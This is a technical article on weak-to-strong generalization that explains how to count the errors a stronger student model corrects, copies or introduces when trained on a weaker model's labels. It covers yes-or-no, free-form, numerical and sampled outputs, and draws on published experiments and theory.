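# Counting the errors a strong model corrects when weak supervision covers free-form answers, reasoning, chess moves and preferences

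## Weak supervision and how corrections are counted in yes-or-no tasks

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. AI safety researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect people to face. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people judge the outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody can check a million lines of intricate code that way. Once AI systems do work that their overseers cannot evaluate, the overseers' labels will contain mistakes, and a model trained on those labels may reproduce or correct them.

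In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this worry experimentally by using a small model in place of the human overseer. Later studies have largely kept their design.

### Three models and one ratio

Burns and colleagues started with a dataset whose correct answers, the ground truth, are known, and split it in half. They finetuned a small language model on the first half, meaning they further trained a model that had already learned from a large body of text. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the other half, errors included, are the weak labels. They then finetuned a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels, and another copy of the large model on the ground truth. That copy's performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with error-free labels.

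The performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the three results into one number:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student has a PGR of 0 if it does only as well as its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its supervisor. The ratio becomes meaningless when the supervisor scores about as well as the ceiling, because the denominator is then close to zero. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, set aside four of its 25 datasets because all three models had near-perfect scores on them.

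Both the ceiling and the scoring require ground truth, which nobody would have for a task beyond human evaluation. The experiment therefore uses tasks with known answers and withholds those answers from the student. PGR remains the usual measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three training steps and formula. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that two of its researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between a small Qwen model and a larger one after seven days of work on existing methods.

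### The four cells

PGR compares overall scores. To see which errors a student has corrected, we have to compare its answers with the supervisor's, question by question, on a test set that neither has trained on. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the supervisor and the student each got it right.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right | new error |
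| **Supervisor wrong** | correction | copied error |

Engineers who replace an old model with a new one use the same division. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call the corrections "positive flips" and the new errors "negative flips". They focus mostly on negative flips because users notice when an update breaks something that used to work.

In a yes-or-no task there is only one wrong answer to each question. If both models are wrong, they have given the same answer. (With more than two possible answers they could be wrong in different ways, a changed error.) So the two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong:

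disagreement = corrections + new errors

The student's accuracy is the share of questions in the "both right" and "correction" cells, and the supervisor's is the share in "both right" and "new error". Subtracting one from the other removes the shared cell:

net gain = corrections − new errors

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the number of corrections, and subtracting them gives the number of new errors:

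corrections = (disagreement + net gain) / 2

new errors = (disagreement − net gain) / 2

A reader who has only a paper's summary statistics can therefore fill in the whole table from two accuracies and one disagreement figure. The calculation only works with accuracies. EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the yes cases above the no cases, and a difference in ROC AUC can't be converted into a number of corrected questions.

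Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The supervisor is right on 600 and the student on 700, and they disagree on 200. The net gain is 100 questions, so there are (200 + 100) / 2 = 150 corrections and (200 − 100) / 2 = 50 new errors. Both models are right on 550 questions and both are wrong on 250. The student corrected 150 of the supervisor's 400 errors, a correction rate of 37.5%.

### One PGR, many mixes

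If the strong ceiling in this example is 800 right answers, the PGR is (700 − 600) / (800 − 600) = 0.5. This calculation doesn't use the disagreement, which could be anywhere from 100 to 700 questions with the same three totals.

| Disagreement | Corrections | New errors | Correction rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| 460 | 280 | 180 | 70% | 0.5 |
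| 700 | 400 | 300 | 100% | 0.5 |

The student in the top row corrects some of its supervisor's errors and makes no new ones. The student in the bottom row corrects every supervisor error but gets half of the supervisor's right answers wrong. Ranking by correction rate alone would put the bottom row first, so the rate needs to be reported together with the new errors.

The row with 460 disagreements is what chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on error consistency, which measures how much two models are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would predict. For two unrelated models that are right 60% and 70% of the time, the expected overlap is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so they would disagree on 46% of the questions. A student that had learned nothing from its supervisor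 and was right on a random 70% of questions would "correct" 70% of the supervisor's errors. The student in the worked example corrects only 37.5%. Its answers match the supervisor's on 80% of questions, so its error consistency is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A score of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance, and 1 would mean complete overlap.

Such offsetting changes occur in real models. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those images split evenly, one version corrects the other's errors on 5.2% of all images and makes new errors on another 5.2%, for a net gain of zero.

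A sharper case comes from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who call the effect "pseudolabel correction". Their weak supervisor was a crude rule for film reviews: positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. On negative reviews the rule had an error rate of 11%, the student disagreed with it on 12%, and the student's own error rate was 4%. Put through the identity, these figures give corrections on about 9.5% of the reviews and new errors on 2.5%, a correction rate of some 86%. On positive reviews the rule was wrong 33% of the time, disagreement was 29% and the student was wrong 35% of the time. There the student corrected about two fifths of the rule's errors and still finished behind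 it, because it made slightly more new errors than corrections. (Each published figure is the worst of five training runs, so the split is approximate.)

In yes-or-no tasks, the student's disagreement with its weak supervisor only sets an upper limit on the net gain, which the student reaches if it makes no new errors. Some of the theory makes disagreement look more informative than this. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for a simple linear student that predicts numbers and can represent the true answer, the fall in squared error equals the squared distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels, so all of the disagreement is improvement.

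### How often students copied errors

Burns and colleagues ran their language experiments on 22 classification datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, and they made every dataset binary. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model had to label the pair correct or incorrect. They also balanced the two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The percentages are 2023 results for models that developers have long since replaced.

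With plain finetuning on weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results were mixed on chess puzzles and poor on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues also saved the supervisor's predictions on the test questions, which let them measure how often the student agreed with the supervisor, both over all questions and separately for those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. In a binary task, the split figures express the four cell counts as rates. Agreement where the supervisor is wrong is the share of its errors that the student copies, or one minus the correction rate. In the 1,000-question example, it is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%, while agreement where the supervisor is right is 550 out of 600, or about 92%.

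Overall agreement under plain finetuning was consistently high, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors, and the four cells support this interpretation. Agreement is "both right" plus copied errors, and supervisor accuracy is "both right" plus new errors, so when agreement is higher, copied errors outnumber new ones.

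More surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and agreement dropped most on the questions where the supervisor was wrong. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives, including mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that fitting the errors of other, smaller models is hard for pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Lang and colleagues' theoretical work is compatible with this explanation, showing that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors elsewhere.

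If that is the mechanism, the correction rate should depend on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as their number. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those weak labels with ground truth randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. They also made imitation trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that revealed the weak label. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks.

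The main reason for caution about the size trend is that it might weaken or reverse with people as supervisors. Large models may find a small model's mistakes hard to imitate but human mistakes easy, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, as Burns and colleagues point out. The relation between supervisor and student also matters among ordinary models. Across 12 model pairs, Goel and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where the student differed more from its supervisor.

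### The confidence loss

Plain finetuning penalizes the student for every departure from the weak label, justified or not. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for holding to its own view:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the standard penalty for the distance between a predicted probability and its target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rose from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. This is equivalent to training on a blend of the weak label and the student's own rounded prediction. For example, if the weak label puts the probability of "yes" at 0.2 and the student puts it at 0.8, which rounds to 1, the blended target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then leaves the student's prediction unchanged,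 whereas plain finetuning would pull it down towards 0.2.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, and most of the drop came on questions the supervisor got wrong, so they were copying fewer errors rather than disagreeing more on all questions. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement dropped below the student's own accuracy. By the same cell arithmetic as before, this happens only when corrections outnumber copied errors, that is, when the correction rate exceeds one half.

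The gain from the confidence loss looks much less certain at smaller scale. EleutherAI used a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model of 8 billion and found positive PGR on all 21 usable datasets. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of them, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, which is weak evidence of any benefit. This need not contradict the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues also saw large improvements only when the student was far bigger than its supervisor.

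The loss does not transfer directly to generated text because its rounding threshold depends on a prior over how often each label occurs (half yes and half no in these datasets). Such a prior is practical only when there are few classes.

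## Disagreement when there are many possible wrong answers

Suppose two language models are asked for the capital of Australia, and the weak supervisor answers "Sydney" while the student answers "Melbourne". The student disagrees with the supervisor but hasn't corrected its error, because the capital is Canberra. This can happen whenever a question has three or more possible answers, but not in a yes-or-no task, where a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Free-form questions, which a model answers in its own words or numbers, allow the most wrong answers.

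The "both wrong" cell therefore splits into copied errors and changed errors:

| | Student right | Student wrong, same answer | Student wrong, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right | impossible | new error |
| **Supervisor wrong** | correction | copied error | changed error |

The table assumes that each question has one right answer, that different wordings of an answer count as the same answer, and that the grading contains no mistakes.

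A changed error counts as a disagreement but has no effect on either model's accuracy, since both models are wrong on that question. Net gain is still corrections minus new errors, but disagreement gets a third term:

disagreement = corrections + new errors + changed errors

Solving for corrections and new errors as before now gives:

corrections = (disagreement + net gain − changed errors) / 2

new errors = (disagreement − net gain − changed errors) / 2

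Anyone who applies the yes-or-no formulas to free-form answers will overstate both corrections and new errors, each by half the number of changed errors.

### Bounds on the number of corrections

The two accuracies, the disagreement and the cells' total of 100% give four equations for five unknown cells, so a reader with only these summary figures can put limits on the number of corrections but can't calculate it exactly.

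The lower limit comes from net gain. New errors only subtract from it, so there must be at least as many corrections as the net gain, and there can't be fewer than zero. For the upper limit, the student can't correct more errors than the supervisor made. Setting changed errors to zero in the formula above gives a second ceiling. Together:

max(0, net gain) ≤ corrections ≤ min(supervisor's error share, (disagreement + net gain) / 2)

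Take a free-form test of 1,000 questions on which the supervisor is right 600 times, the student is right 700 times, and they give different answers to 350 questions. The net gain is 100, so there are at least 100 corrections. The supervisor made 400 errors, but (350 + 100) / 2 = 225 is the tighter ceiling. Three ways of filling in the table show the range:

| | Fewest corrections | In between | Most corrections |
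|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 550 | 475 |
| Corrections | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| New errors | 0 | 50 | 125 |
| Copied errors | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| Changed errors | 250 | 150 | 0 |
| Correction rate | 25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

All three columns have the same accuracies and the same disagreement, and therefore the same PGR. The yes-or-no formulas would give 225 corrections and 125 new errors for each column, but these counts are right only for the last. If the middle column is correct, the formulas overstate corrections by half and give more than twice the actual number of new errors.

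On hard tasks, two further limits can narrow the range a good deal. Corrections can't outnumber the student's right answers, and they can't be fewer than the disagreements minus the student's errors, because every disagreement on which the student is right is a correction. Suppose a supervisor is right on 10% of questions and a student on 20%, and they disagree on 95%. The first pair of limits puts corrections between 10% and 52.5% of all questions. The extra limits narrow this to between 15% and 20%.

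Readers can work out the number of corrections if a paper also reports how often the student disagrees with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got right. Any different answer to those questions is wrong, so these disagreements are the student's new errors, and adding the net gain to them gives the corrections. In the middle column, the student departs from 50 of the supervisor's 600 right answers and the net gain is 100, so there are 50 + 100 = 150 corrections. Researchers who have the right-or-wrong grade of each answer can count the corrections directly. They need to compare the student's wrong answers with the supervisor's only to separate copied errors from changed ones.

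### Disagreement on the supervisor's errors

In a yes-or-no task, the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student disagrees is the correction rate. With more possible answers, this share also includes changed errors:

disagreement on supervisor's errors = (corrections + changed errors) / supervisor's errors

In the middle column above, the student departs from 300 of the supervisor's 400 errors (75%) and corrects 150 (37.5%). The two figures can move in opposite directions. The student departs from 87.5% of the supervisor's errors in the column with the fewest corrections, but only 56.25% in the column with the most. With the three totals fixed, each additional correction comes with one more new error and two fewer changed errors, so the student departs from one fewer of the supervisor's errors. A researcher who treated a drop in agreement on the supervisor's errors as a rise in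 corrections would rank these three students in reverse order.

Comparing overall agreement with accuracy, as before, still shows whether copied errors outnumber new errors and whether corrections outnumber copied errors. But the correction rate can now be one half or less even when corrections outnumber copied errors, because changed errors count as neither. In the example, corrections outnumber copied errors in all three columns, but the correction rate is below one half in two of them.

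Copied errors become more informative as the number of possible answers grows. Two unrelated models with the accuracies in the example will both be wrong on about 12% of questions. In a yes-or-no task, all of these look like copied errors. On a test with four options, if the wrong choices are evenly spread, the models will pick the same wrong option in a third of these cases, giving 4% copied errors and 8% changed errors. Two unrelated models would seldom produce the same wrong six-digit number, so a match of that kind is good evidence that the student learned the mistake from its supervisor. However, some wrong answers, such as "Sydney", are so popular that a student might well give them without having seen the supervisor's label.

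### Misfit in numerical predictions

The arithmetic above treats disagreement as neutral: it could be good or bad. Several theorists have looked for conditions under which disagreement must be good. One line of this work starts with *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur study students that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit, and prove that

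student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where each error is an average squared distance from the truth. The student improves by at least as much as it disagrees.

The proof allows the supervisor to be any function, but it needs three assumptions. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is another function it can learn. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of the network. Second, one of these functions must give the true answer to every question, an assumption called realizability. Third, training must find the function closest to the weak labels over all possible questions, rather than over a limited sample.

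The geometric argument treats each function as a point. The truth and the student both lie inside the convex set, the supervisor usually lies outside it, and the student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the line to the truth and the line to the supervisor is therefore at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would reach a point closer to the supervisor. That point would also be in the set, because the set is convex, so the student would not be the nearest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

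An example shows why this result doesn't carry over to counting corrections. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions is 3, and the student can only give the same number for both. The supervisor's labels are 5 and 3, so the student fits them best by answering 4 both times. The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, the misfit is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and the student's error is 1. The inequality holds with equality, so all of the disagreement is improvement. Counted by exact answers, though, the student made no corrections, one changed error on the first question, and one new error on the second, which the supervisor had right.

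In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that students' improvement closely tracked their misfit. The inequality was less reliable as a numerical bound. When the student learns from a limited sample and can only approximate the truth, the right-hand side of the inequality includes extra error terms. On one molecular dataset, the bound without those terms, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, was negative for four of the eight supervisors. An average squared error can't be negative, so the omitted terms must have been substantial.

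In their most useful experiment for interpreting disagreement, the better model supervised the worse one, and the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. The same reversal occurred without a deliberate swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data. The larger network learned a poorer representation of the data than the smaller one, and its disagreement with the smaller network again reflected lost accuracy. The same amount of misfit can therefore mean that the student improved or got worse, and knowing that the student is the larger model isn't enough to tell which.

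### Misfit in classification

The theorem above covers squared error only, and its authors expected that in classification the kind of disagreement might matter as well as the amount. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences. To build one, take a bowl-shaped function ψ and draw the tangent to it at a point y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of the curve above this tangent at another point x:

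D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y) × (x − y)

With ψ(x) = x², this works out to (x − y)², the squared error. With the negative entropy of a probability distribution as ψ, it gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. All Bregman divergences obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem, so the same geometric proof goes through. For classification it yields:

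student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student, weak label)

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the theorem requires training that minimizes KL(student, weak label). Ordinary finetuning minimizes KL(weak label, student), so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires a convex set of classifiers, but the average of two standard classifiers usually isn't itself a standard classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's representation. This adds an error term that grows with the square root of c/k, where c is the number of classes.

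Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method on four text datasets, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger versions of GPT-2. Larger students had more misfit and lower loss, and on three of the datasets accuracy never fell as the students grew. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, contrary to the inequality, so part of the disagreement did not reduce loss. They attributed this gap largely to a lack of realizability, since even students trained on the ground truth had a noticeable test loss. When they scored the models against the predictions of the best such student instead of the ground truth, misfit and improvement matched more closely.

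All of this concerns loss, and they point out that no theorem guarantees a corresponding link with accuracy. An example with three possible answers shows why. Suppose the right answer is A, and the supervisor gives probabilities of 0.1 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.1 to C. The student gives 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.4 to C. The student's cross-entropy on this question is 1.2, much lower than the supervisor's 2.3. But its top answer is C instead of the supervisor's B, which is still wrong and so counts as a changed error.

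The result also holds less well when there are many classes. On synthetic data, the relation between misfit and improvement became noisier with 100 classes. On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, averaging more classifiers didn't consistently bring misfit and improvement closer together as it did elsewhere. The theory allows a gap between them that grows with the square root of c/k, where c is the number of classes and k is the number of classifiers averaged. With 100 classifiers, this value is about 0.14 for a yes-or-no task and 3.2 for ImageNet. Both values leave out an unknown constant, so only the increase from one to the other is meaningful. The observed gap was generally smaller than the theory allows.

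Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both convexity and realizability from the assumptions. Their inequality applies on average over the randomness in training the two models:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

The residual is the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from what Xu and colleagues call the "posterior mean" teacher, the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. If the student's predictions match this average, the residual is zero and the misfit is a guaranteed improvement. They prove that this happens in one form of linear regression once the student is large enough.

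This suggests that a student is likely to correct mistakes that vary from one training run of the supervisor to the next, because averaging cancels them, but not mistakes that every such supervisor would make. Researchers can't normally compute the posterior mean teacher, although Xu and colleagues suggest approximating it by averaging several supervisors. Their result, too, is about expected loss.

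### Pseudolabel correction and expansion

Lang and colleagues use a different approach that comes much closer to counting corrections. Their theory treats labels as right or wrong instead of measuring distances, and it allows any number of classes. The intuition is that a student that treats similar inputs alike can't also reproduce scattered mistakes.

They start by dividing the inputs into groups that share the same true label, such as all negative film reviews. Within each group, the supervisor labels some items correctly and others incorrectly. Each item also has neighbours, for instance its paraphrases. The student is robust at an item if it gives the item and its neighbours the same label. (A more general version needs this only for most neighbours.)

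Suppose the student is right and robust on an item that the supervisor labelled correctly, and the supervisor mislabelled one of that item's neighbours in the same group. The student gives both items the same label, and both have the same true label, so the student is also right on the neighbour and corrects the supervisor's error.

How many corrections this produces depends on how well the correctly labelled items connect to the incorrectly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. If the expansion is c, any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled items that the student could get right has neighbours making up at least c times as large a share of the incorrectly labelled items. (This c has nothing to do with the number of classes above.) One step in their proof is therefore a lower limit on the correction rate within a group:

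correction rate ≥ c × share of the supervisor's right answers on which the student is right and robust

Their film-review experiment allows a rough check. For negative reviews, they measured an expansion of 0.85, and the reported error rates imply that the student kept about 97% of the rule's right answers. Together these put the floor on the correction rate at about 82%, just under the actual rate of about 86%. For positive reviews, the expansion was 0.50 and the student kept about 77% of the right answers, which gives a floor of about 38%, compared with an actual rate of about 41%. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that the student is robust throughout, and the heuristic search used to measure expansion may have missed worse cases.

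To bound the student's overall error, new errors have to be included too. For a student that is robust everywhere, the simpler of their two bounds is

student's error ≤ disagreement + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in the group. It applies only if the expansion condition holds and the student's disagreement with the weak labels is small enough. A tighter version gave limits of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, each within two points of the student's actual error rate. Only the first limit was below the rule's own error rate, which matches where the student beat the rule.

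More disagreement raises this upper bound on the student's error, whereas it lowers the bound in the misfit theorems. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the misfit theorems, the student's departures from the weak labels reduce the total error by construction. In the expansion theory, the links between neighbours already guarantee some corrections, and any further disagreement might be new errors. The student therefore does best when it fits the weak labels as closely as it can while still treating neighbours alike.

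With more than two classes, the extra disagreement may also come from changed errors, where the strong model replaces one wrong answer with another. The proof still holds, because it only requires disagreement to be at least as large as corrections and new errors combined. But changed errors raise the disagreement without adding corrections, so they loosen the bound.

The bound also requires the supervisor to be wrong on some items in every group, but on fewer than half of them. As the error rate approaches one half, a student that treats similar items alike has less basis for spreading the right label rather than the wrong one. This limit is natural in a yes-or-no task but seems stricter than necessary when there are many classes. The theorem excludes a supervisor that labels 40% of a group correctly and scatters the other 60% across a hundred wrong labels, even though the right label is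 still by far the most common.

### Questions that each have their own answer

Classification tasks reuse a few labels, but almost every question in arithmetic or general knowledge has its own answer. This undermines the expansion theory at its first step. If items are grouped by true answer, many groups will contain a single question. The supervisor's error rate in such a group is either 0 or 1, and the theorem excludes both values.

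One fix is to let each group contain all the phrasings of one question. The error rate is then the share of phrasings the supervisor gets wrong, which can fall between 0 and one half. This would let the theory explain how a student corrects occasional errors on questions the supervisor usually gets right. It would not cover a misconception that leads the supervisor to the same wrong answer for every phrasing.

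Treating problems with the same solution method as neighbours does not help either. The proof requires neighbours to have the same answer, but 17 × 23 and 18 × 24 have different answers even though the same procedure solves both. A student that had learned multiplication in pretraining could well correct the supervisor on both, but it would do so because of the shared method, which the expansion theory does not represent.

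A researcher could instead pair each question with a candidate answer and ask whether the pair is correct, as Burns and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. This restores a small set of shared labels and removes changed errors. It also changes the task from producing answers to judging them, and a student that judges answers well won't necessarily produce correct ones.

The misfit theorems don't need shared answers in the same way, but they do need predictions that can be averaged. Although "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have no average, two probability distributions over possible answers do, so in principle each possible answer could be a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), ten-token answers alone would give about 10⁴⁷ classes, which makes an error term that grows with the number of classes useless. The version by Xu and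 colleagues has no such term, but its residual depends on how far the student is from the truth, which nobody knows for the questions of interest.

Applying the theorems to one token at a time is more realistic, since the vocabulary is the same for every question. But a yes-or-no task with 100 classifiers has a ratio c/k of 0.02, and matching that ratio with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 2.5 million classifiers. The theorems would also bound only the average loss per token, so a student could predict nearly all of a worked solution better than its supervisor and still get wrong the one number that determines whether the answer is right.

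Theory that deals more directly with generated answers is less optimistic. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its statistical framework, finetuning on weak labels doesn't produce a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the truth as the amount of data grows. This is because the strong model's starting point and the weak labels are both biased, and in general no mixture of the two removes both biases. The proof rules out full recovery of the truth within that framework, even with unlimited data, but it doesn't establish how many of the supervisor's errors a student might correct. In an accompanying experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

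## Separating correction from sampling luck and from what the student already knew

When a student is right and its weak supervisor is wrong, the student may have learned from the weak labels, already known the answer, or reached it by chance. "Correction" can therefore refer to three different comparisons. The tables so far compare the student's answer with the weak label. A researcher can also compare the trained student with the untrained student, the same pretrained model before it saw any weak labels. The third comparison is between the student's answers to the questions it trained on and its answers to held-out questions, which can differ.

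### Corrections that come from random sampling

Language models usually generate text by picking each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so one model can give two different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and is sampled twice. The first sample is wrong on 40% of the questions, and the second is right on 60% of those, so 24% of all questions count as corrections. The second sample is also wrong on 40% of the questions the first got right, which is another 24% of all questions. The correction rate is 60%, but the net gain is zero because both samples come from the same model.

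Accuracy alone doesn't show how many such corrections to expect. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong produces none. What matters is the chance of success on each question. Call this chance w for the supervisor and s for the student. If their samples are independent,

corrections = average of (1 − w) × s

new errors = average of w × (1 − s)

A second sample from the supervisor would itself correct an average of (1 − w) × w. Subtracting this leaves the corrections that resampling can't explain:

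corrections beyond resampling = average of (1 − w) × (s − w)

If a supervisor has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and a student has a 70% chance, the student corrects the supervisor's errors on 28% of questions. A second sample from the supervisor would correct them on 24%. The student makes new errors on 18% of questions, compared with 24% for the second sample. Fewer new errors therefore account for 6 points of the student's 10-point net gain, and additional corrections account for the other 4.

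If the weak labels are fixed, a researcher can sample the student many times on each wrongly labeled question and average its success rate across those questions. This expected correction rate removes the luck in the student's answers, but not the luck in the labels. A supervisor that sampled its labels will have mislabeled some questions it usually gets right, and these errors are easy to correct.

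### Greedy answers, majority answers and pass@k

Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest next token, which removes the random draw but also hides how close the decision was. A majority answer is the most common one among many samples. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is right, which for independent samples has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is right. These rules can give very different verdicts on the same model:

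| Chance of the right answer | Chance of the commonest wrong answer | Majority of many samples | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | right | 99.4% |
| 20% | 50% | wrong | 89.3% |
| 2% | 90% | wrong | 18.3% |

Greedy decoding often agrees with the majority, but not always, because the likeliest first token need not lead to the likeliest final answer.

Pass@k is a poor way to count corrections of a single weak label, since the student gets k attempts and the supervisor got one. It is better for testing whether the untrained student could already produce the right answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that pretrained models match or beat their further-trained versions on pass@k when k is large enough. However, random guessing passes 99.9% of yes-or-no questions at k = 10, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based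 LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right final answer through flawed reasoning.

The decoding rule can also affect whether training appears to have corrected an error. If training raises the probability of the right answer in the top row from 40% to 95%, single-sample accuracy on that question rises by 55 points, but the majority answer stays the same. Changing the sampling procedure can have a similar effect without any training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which sampling an untrained model from a sharpened distribution, which favours likelier outputs more strongly, came close to the results of reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy before and after training should therefore be measured with the same decoding rule.

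### The before-and-after table

Adding the untrained student to the comparison gives eight cells. The table below uses the 1,000 questions from the original yes-or-no example, with 600 correct weak labels, 700 correct answers from the trained student, 150 corrections and 50 new errors. Students A and B share all these totals but differ in which questions they answered correctly before training.

| Weak label | Untrained student | Trained student | Interpretation | A | B |
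|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | knowledge kept | 360 | 510 |
| right | right | wrong | knowledge lost | 10 | 30 |
| right | wrong | right | knowledge elicited or taught | 190 | 40 |
| right | wrong | wrong | still wrong | 40 | 20 |
| wrong | right | right | correction: knowledge kept | 50 | 140 |
| wrong | right | wrong | knowledge lost | 30 | 60 |
| wrong | wrong | right | correction: knowledge elicited | 100 | 10 |
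| wrong | wrong | wrong | still wrong | 220 | 190 |

Training raised student A from 450 right answers to 700, and lowered student B from 740 to 700. Both still have the original example's PGR of 0.5 and correction rate of 37.5%. But 100 of A's 150 corrections appeared during training, compared with only 10 of B's. ("Elicited" is an interpretation: the student might have learned the answer from right labels on related questions.)

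Random sampling affects this table too. If each model answers once, a student that training left unchanged will still seem to have gained some answers and lost others. The difference between the two cells is more reliable, because chance gains and losses cancel on average:

effect of training on the correction rate = (elicited − lost) / supervisor's errors

where both counts cover only questions with wrong weak labels. This equals the trained student's correction rate minus the untrained student's. For A the rate rises from 20% to 37.5%, and for B it falls from 50% to 37.5%. A paper only has to report the untrained student's accuracy on the supervisor's errors for readers to work this out.

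Student B's pattern occurs in real experiments. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark, the supervisor scored 32.2%, the finetuned student 52.0%, and the ceiling, a copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning, 80.2%. The finetuned student thus recovered 41% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. But the student had scored 60.2% before any training, so finetuning on these solutions lowered its number of correct answers by 41.

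They scored one random sample per problem, but sampling luck is unlikely to explain a loss this large. The same student's fall from 40% to 35% on a competition benchmark is much weaker evidence, because that benchmark has only 40 problems and the fall is a difference of two problems.

Goel and colleagues found the opposite pattern in yes-or-no tasks. Averaged over 180 training runs, the untrained student scored 75.1%, the weak supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 46%, which understates the effect of training because PGR measures gains from the supervisor's score and the student started below it. Training closed 66% of the distance from the untrained student to the ceiling.

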